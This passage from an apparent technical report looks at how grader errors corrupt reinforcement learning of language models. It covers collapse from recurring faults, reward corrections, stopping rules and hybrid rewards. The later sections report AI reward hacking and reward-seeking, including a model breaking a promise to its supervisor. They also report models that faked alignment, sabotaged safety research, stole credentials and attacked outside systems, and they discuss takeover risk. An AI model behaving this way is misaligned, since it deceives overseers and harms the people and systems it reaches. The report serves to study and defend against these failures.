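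They repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as triggers. When a sequence was common at the start and had a negative $C$, accuracy collapsed. Common sequences with a positive $C$ usually stopped progress early without undoing it. Rare sequences with a positive $C$ could spread along with right answers and have the same effect, while rare ones with a negative $C$ tended to disappear. A developer can estimate a pattern's initial frequency and $C$ before training, but only if somebody has thought to look for that pattern.

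J is a poor predictor of the collapse. Suppose a model writes Python in 5% of its answers and always gets those wrong, while its ordinary working is right 20% of the time. A checker with the "python" fault accepts every right answer and about 6% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.94. But an answer that begins in Python always scores 1, while one that begins with ordinary working scores 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes Python more common, and accuracy falls towards zero. J stays at or above zero throughout, because the checker never rejects a right answer. The equation with J doesn't predict the collapse because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be accepted and ignores that a model commits to an approach before it reaches a result.

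A more accurate checker can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses their checker accepted, so that it allowed errors on only one side of the right answer. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. For a sum of 79.637, a checker with a two-sided tolerance of 10% would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and the safest estimate is the right answer itself. If the checker accepts only errors above the right answer, the safest estimate is about 83.6, so the model learns to overestimate.

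The experiment used artificial faults, small models and a single kind of arithmetic, so the results don't establish how often real graders cause a collapse. But a collapse has also happened with a fault that nobody planted. The fine-tuned grader in Huang and colleagues' training runs had the same kind of fault and accepted meaningless answers.

### When errors average out

These results are mostly compatible. Random errors raise an answer's score on some attempts and lower it on others, so better answers still score higher on average over many attempts. A recurring error shifts the score in the same direction every time, so it doesn't average out.

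An average J doesn't show this difference. Suppose 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, and half of the model's wrong answers to those questions match the recorded ones. If right answers are equally common on all questions, the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so the average J is 0.85. But J is 1 on nine tenths of the questions and −0.5 on the rest. With enough training, the model gets 90% of the questions right and confidently repeats the recorded mistake on the other 10%. If the same errors were spread at random over all the questions, Rad and colleagues' equation would predict that the model eventually learns every right answer.

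The earlier bridge question is in the last 10%. Three of the six wrong answers match the incorrect key and neither of the two right answers does, so J is −0.5. More training only makes the model more likely to answer 1931.

Persistent grading errors don't always make the wrong answers they reward more common. In Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises, weak tests rewarded some faulty programs, but those programs did not become more common, perhaps because the small models had no simple habit that would pass the tests on many exercises.

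Random grading errors may do more than slow training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, with controlled false positives and false negatives added to the rewards. As the number of answers per question increased, the gap in accuracy between models trained with noisy and accurate rewards persisted, and each increase in computing power brought less improvement than the last.

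The gap formula suggests a reason. A larger group gives a better estimate of the average advantage, but that average approaches but doesn't exceed $J/\sigma$. With 20% right answers and a J of 0.85, no number of extra answers can raise the gap from 1.9 to 2.5. The experiment doesn't rule out that more training steps could close the difference in accuracy. But Rad and colleagues had also expected extra answers to help, and a developer with a fixed budget can't count on that.

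The study also found that false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' GRPO result, and the formula predicts the same if the models solved more than half of the problems.

### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows how often the grader is wrong, they can try to remove the error from the scores. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The simpler one, which they call the backward correction, replaces the grader's score $r$ with

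$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single score. The corrected score is unbiased: it equals the true score on average. Right answers have an average score of $t$, which is corrected to $(t-f)/J = 1$, and wrong answers have an average score of $f$, which is corrected to 0. For the grader with $f = 0.10$ and $J = 0.85$, an accepted answer gets 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.12.

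This correction has no effect in standard GRPO when J is positive. It subtracts the same number from every score in a group, then divides every score by the same J. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the subtraction, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the division. If the grader's J is negative, the correction reverses the sign of every advantage.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, keeps part of the correction, which multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.18 for this grader. If the developer uses one J for all questions, this has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. It can restore lost speed but does not change the order of the answers within each group.

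El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also correct the standard deviation. They calculate the variance of the corrected scores and subtract the amount that grading errors are expected to have added. For the ordinary questions with 20% right answers, the variance is 0.273, of which errors contribute 0.113. The remaining 0.160 is the variance that a perfect grader would produce, so the gap returns to 2.5.

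That holds for large groups, but the results can be erratic in small ones. If the grader accepts one answer out of eight, the correction raises that answer's advantage from about 2.5 to 4.6. On hard questions, a single accepted answer is often a false positive, so the correction can greatly reinforce an individual mistake, despite being right on average.

The team tested the method by training Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on grade-school problems. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. With error-free rewards, the model reached 78.4%.

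| Source of the errors | No correction | Corrected scores only | Scores and standard deviation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the true score | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-based reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop from 76.5 to 72.8 as evidence that both the scores and the standard deviation need correcting. But by their own algebra, the first two columns describe the same training method, so the 3.7-point difference probably reflects chance. The improvements in the last column are all smaller than that. Their consistent direction is encouraging, but the experiment needs more runs. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on the same problems by 2.3 to 6.7 points when reward models supplied the scores.

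Both methods need good estimates of the error rates. To get them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the problems and made wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones. Such answers may be easier or harder for a reward model to reject than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Even with about 750 answers of each kind, their guarantee allows an error of around a fifth in J.

Cai and colleagues' other method, the forward correction, changes the weights of accepted and rejected answers in the training update and needs only the false negative rate. A small language model can estimate that rate during training by rechecking rejected answers. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections gave better results in mathematics than uncorrected training, and that the forward correction led to faster learning and was more robust to heavy noise.

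Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction didn't help when the recorded answers were wrong. They made half of the mathematics answers wrong and gave the method the true error rates, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They also tried Dr. GRPO and three other modified algorithms. None improved on plain GRPO by more than two points across all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct answers.

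Models trained on BIRD's original queries with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected queries. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, training with the forward correction was clearly worse than training on the original queries without it.

A formula based on average error rates fails on the bridge question. The backward correction changes the score for 1931 from 1 to 1.06 and the score for 1932 from 0 to −0.12, so 1931 still scores higher. The forward correction also uses only the grader's verdicts and an average error rate, which don't identify the questions with a wrong key. Finding the error in this key requires checking when the bridge opened.

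## Checking scores against the truth during training

Average error rates also go out of date, which makes corrections based on them less reliable. Training moves the model towards whatever the grader accepts, so a grader can pass its audit and fail a few hundred steps later, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

Suppose the audited grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the wrong ones it accepts are exactly those that end with a certain confident phrase. Wrong answers with the phrase always score 1, so GRPO makes the phrase more common. Once 60% of wrong answers contain it, the grader accepts 60% of wrong answers, and its J has fallen from 0.85 to 0.35. If 20% of answers are right throughout, the average score has risen from 27% to 67%. The correction formula doesn't help, because with the old error rates it estimates accuracy at (0.67 − 0.10)/0.85, or 67%,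 instead of 20%.

### Two curves on one plot

The basic check is to plot the grader's average score at each training step alongside the share of correct answers in a fresh audit sample from the same step. Egashira and colleagues could plot both curves continuously because their questions were sums, so they could score all 256 answers in each step with both the faulty checker and an exact one. Most developers need people or a stronger grader to mark the audit sample, so they get a new point on the second curve only every few dozen steps.

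Some gap between the curves is normal. If the error rates stay at their audited values and a share $\theta$ of the answers is right, the gap should be

$$f(1-\theta) - (1-t)\,\theta = 0.10 - 0.15\,\theta$$

for this grader. That is 7 points when 20% of the answers are right and 4 points at 40%. In a healthy run the gap therefore shrinks as the model improves, and a widening gap is a sign that the error rates have changed.

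| Grader's score | Share of right answers | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises, with a shrinking gap | The model is learning and the grader still works | Continue |
| Rises | Flat | The model is getting better at passing, not at solving | Read the newly accepted answers |
| Rises | Falls | Answers that exploit the grader are displacing real attempts | Stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint |
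| Near 100% | Much lower | The grader accepts almost everything, so most groups have no effect | Repair the grader before training further |
| Flat | Rises | A form of right answer that the grader rejects is becoming common | Read the rejected answers |
| Falls | Falls | The fault may be outside the grader, such as a length limit that cuts off responses | Check the training settings |

*Hybrid Reinforcement* reports a real example of the third pattern. The researchers trained models with a reward model as the only grader. On questions that a rule-based checker couldn't verify, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150.

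In a run that mixed in questions the checker could verify, accuracy rose to about 80% at step 100, then fell almost to zero by step 150 while the reward kept rising. At step 100, the run would have looked successful on both curves. With only verifiable questions, the same reward model caused no collapse.

Length and format are much easier to track than correctness. A program can record the median length, the language, the share of answers without a box, and the most common openings and endings. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to label a sample immediately, but not to stop the run, because only labels can show whether the model is exploiting the reward. One-character answers meant exploitation in Huang and colleagues' run, but Qwen's switch to Chinese in Egashira and colleagues' experiment came before real progress.

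### A stopping rule

The following rule would suit a run of about 500 steps with right-or-wrong scores:

1. Before training, label 1,000 of the model's answers, measure the grader's error rates, and work out the gap to expect at each level of accuracy.
2. Every 25 steps, save a checkpoint and label 200 new answers, each to a different question.
3. If the gap is more than 5 points above the expected value, pause and label another 200 answers from the same checkpoint. If the second sample is also over the limit, go back to the last checkpoint that passed and repair the grader.
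4. Between checks, label a sample at once if the grader accepts more than 95% of answers, if the average score rises by 10 points within ten steps, or if the median length changes by a third.

The 5-point limit is based on the sample size. With the error rates above, the gap in a sample of 200 exceeds the limit by chance about 1% of the time. Over 20 checks, the chance of a needless pause is roughly one in five, but the chance of a needless return to an earlier checkpoint is less than 1%. If the grader starts to accept 23% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the gap widens by about 10 points and will exceed the limit in both samples more than 90% of the time. A grader with higher error rates needs larger samples or a looser limit.

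The checks are 25 steps apart because the first collapse in *Hybrid Reinforcement* took fewer than 50 steps. Twenty checks and the initial audit require 5,000 labels, which would take over 300 hours if two readers each spent two minutes on every label. A stronger grader with reference answers can do most of the labeling if people label a random part of each sample and use those labels to correct the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference. The stronger grader must not share the weaknesses of the one used in training, or both graders' scores will rise while the answers get worse.

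Zhang's experiment with weak Python tests showed that a wide gap doesn't prove the model has got worse. The rule therefore tracks changes in the gap rather than its size. A developer who finds a harmless cause for a change can measure the error rates again and continue.

### Using a perfect checker some of the time

Some developers have an accurate checker that takes too many resources to run on every answer. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use is enough by alternating faulty checkers with an exact one. When the faulty checker alone made the model stop improving early, using the exact checker once every ten steps mostly solved the problem, though training was slower. When the faulty checker caused a collapse, using the exact checker once every ten steps only delayed it, and preventing it required using the exact checker every second step.

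In most cases the faulty checker still ended up accepting nearly all wrong answers. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so every answer passed. Steps with the faulty checker then had no effect, and the model learned only from the exact steps. This explains why such a small share of exact steps can be enough for a plateau. In a collapse, the faulty steps teach the wrong method, which the exact steps have to undo first.

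In a 500-step run of this size, using exact checks on one step in ten requires 12,800 checks. That many is practical for a slow program or an expensive model, but not for people. A developer also can't know beforehand whether a fault will cause a plateau or a collapse, so they still need both curves.

### Letting a learned score rank answers only within limits

*Hybrid Reinforcement* combines a rule-based checker with a reward model in a method called HERO. The checker divides the group into accepted and rejected answers, and the reward model ranks the answers within each part. If $s$ is an answer's score from the reward model, and the minimum and maximum are those of its part of the group, the combined reward is

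$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if rejected} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if accepted} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a high score from the reward model can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one.

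The table gives results in per cent for Qwen3-4B after training on 2,000 maths problems that the checker could verify. GPT-4o judged the answers for the last column.

| Reward | Four tests with easily checked answers | Two tests with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rule-based checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Adding the two scores worked much less well, reaching at most 58.7% on the first group of tests across three weightings. A reward model ten times as large made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from the limits.

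However, GRPO's normalization weakens these limits. When the checker rejects all eight answers, GRPO divides the small differences between their scores by the scores' small standard deviation. If the scores are evenly spaced, the top answer gets an advantage of +1.53 whether $\alpha$ is 0.05 or 1, so the reward model alone determines the advantages in that group.

HERO also multiplies all of a group's rewards by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The same division cancels this weight, so the reported gains from it (1.2 points on the easily checked tests and 3.8 on one hard-to-check test) must be due to chance or to software that skips the division.

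*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the learned score further. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of the working, only when the checker has rejected every answer in the group. If some answers pass and others fail, the checker alone decides. Before training, the checker rejected every answer from the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder collection.

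In a rejected group, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later scores in the same answer. The step's advantage is that sum minus the mean over all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the steps in one answer score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and those in another score 0.6 and 0.2. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first answer and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second, with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.61. The first answer's advantages are +1.71, +0.23 and −1.08, and the second's are +0.07 and −0.92. Training therefore reinforces the good early steps of a failed answer and discourages its ending.

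Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the sums in a group equally doesn't change the advantages, which blocks one way of exploiting the step scores. But it doesn't block padding an answer with extra steps. If step scores are never negative, each added step raises the sum for every step before it.

The method raised average accuracy over six maths tests from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains. Over two thirds of the smaller model's improvement comes from one test, AMC.

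The evidence for the restriction itself is more convincing. The smaller model's average accuracy was only 10.0% when Agrawal and colleagues rewarded it with the product of the step scores on every question, but 26.7% when they used that product only for groups with no accepted answer. Most of the benefit therefore comes from relying on the checker whenever it accepts an answer in the group, not from the more elaborate calculations.

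They also scored answers to especially hard problems with a second process reward model not used in training. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 from its own grader and 0.03 from the second, while VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. A second grader can therefore warn of exploitation between audits with little extra work. It can't replace the audits, because it scored the two models differently even though they were equally accurate, with less than 2% of answers correct.

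### Retraining the grader

A developer can also add the failures found in an audit to the grader's training data. Zhao and colleagues' work on answers with no content shows that a grader can learn to reject a known kind of failure. But they trained their grader only once, before using it, and it is still unclear whether a model would find a new weakness after each repair.

It makes sense to keep some labelled failures out of the grader's training to test whether the grader has learned the general pattern. The model should restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploitation began, because otherwise it will keep producing variations on the exploit it has already learned. The repaired grader has new error rates, so the stopping rule needs a new initial audit.

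### When a model aims at the score

These remedies all address cases where the score doesn't match the truth. A deeper concern is that a model may learn to pursue the score itself and give right answers only because they score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

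Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, with no notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly well as long as good behaviour is what gets rewarded. Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it is reward-seeking, because it can act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards isn't a reliable check either, since capable models may suspect a test.

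The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a coding style $f$ and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

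$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's taste over that of users. The documents must describe these tastes as conflicting. If they mentioned only the grader, a model trying to please users might assume that users shared the grader's taste.

To validate the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because its training hadn't overcome an existing tendency. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat also had larger gaps than their original versions. The gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one and from 2 to 15 for the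 other.

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other authorities changed little. The fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

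The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can then finish the work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about its usual rate when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task. It became honest when it believed that the grader would reward honesty. That is still worrying, because its honesty depended on that belief.

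This is strong evidence for one training run, though not for reinforcement learning in general. The team examined several other explanations, including that the later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient. A separate OpenAI study of models' reasoning about oversight supports the same conclusion. By the end of capabilities training, that reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in a test.

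### Cheating that spreads

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. Its researchers had taught the model about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

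Stopping the model from cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also worked, presumably because it then didn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. Højmark and colleagues call this second remedy partial and note that it can have unwanted effects of its own.

Researchers have since trained an Opus-class model on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It had never done this before the training. But it appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader, so ordinary tests barely revealed the problem.

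Developers have seen related failures outside such experiments. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests, and the company said in its assessment of the incidents that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It is repairing or removing training environments that reward such misbehaviour, and says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

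### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much broader warning in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Part of the worry, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

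According to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will be useful for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

A year without a takeover would be weak evidence against the forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 10% sees a 90% chance of such a year, and someone who puts it at 1% sees a 99% chance, so it would lower the odds that the first person is right rather than the second by only about 9%. Results from training could be more informative. It would count against the warning if the gap in the grader's favour stopped growing in newer and larger runs, or if models behaved the same whether or not they believed anyone was scoring them.

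Some evidence already supports this. The Opus-class model that learned to cheat showed no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task, and a takeover would seem to require longer-term plans. But this was one model, and its developers can't be sure that their tests would have revealed such plans. The results on reward-seeking also support only one part of Christiano's argument. They don't show whether AI systems will become powerful enough to take over.

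### What a well-grounded reward can't settle

Better-grounded rewards remove opportunities to cheat, and the November 2025 results suggest that this also prevents some of the wider misbehaviour. But even a perfect grader can't distinguish a model whose goal is the right answer from one whose goal is only the reward. Both give the right answer and score 1, so training favours neither. The curves for score and verified correctness also match for both models, because both models' answers are right.

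The difference can appear later. Højmark and colleagues expect that a reward-seeking model may behave badly when grading is absent or no longer matters to it. Both models might learn to answer 1932 to the bridge question. If they later believed that a new grader followed the local history, the reward-seeking model would switch to 1931, while the other would still answer 1932.
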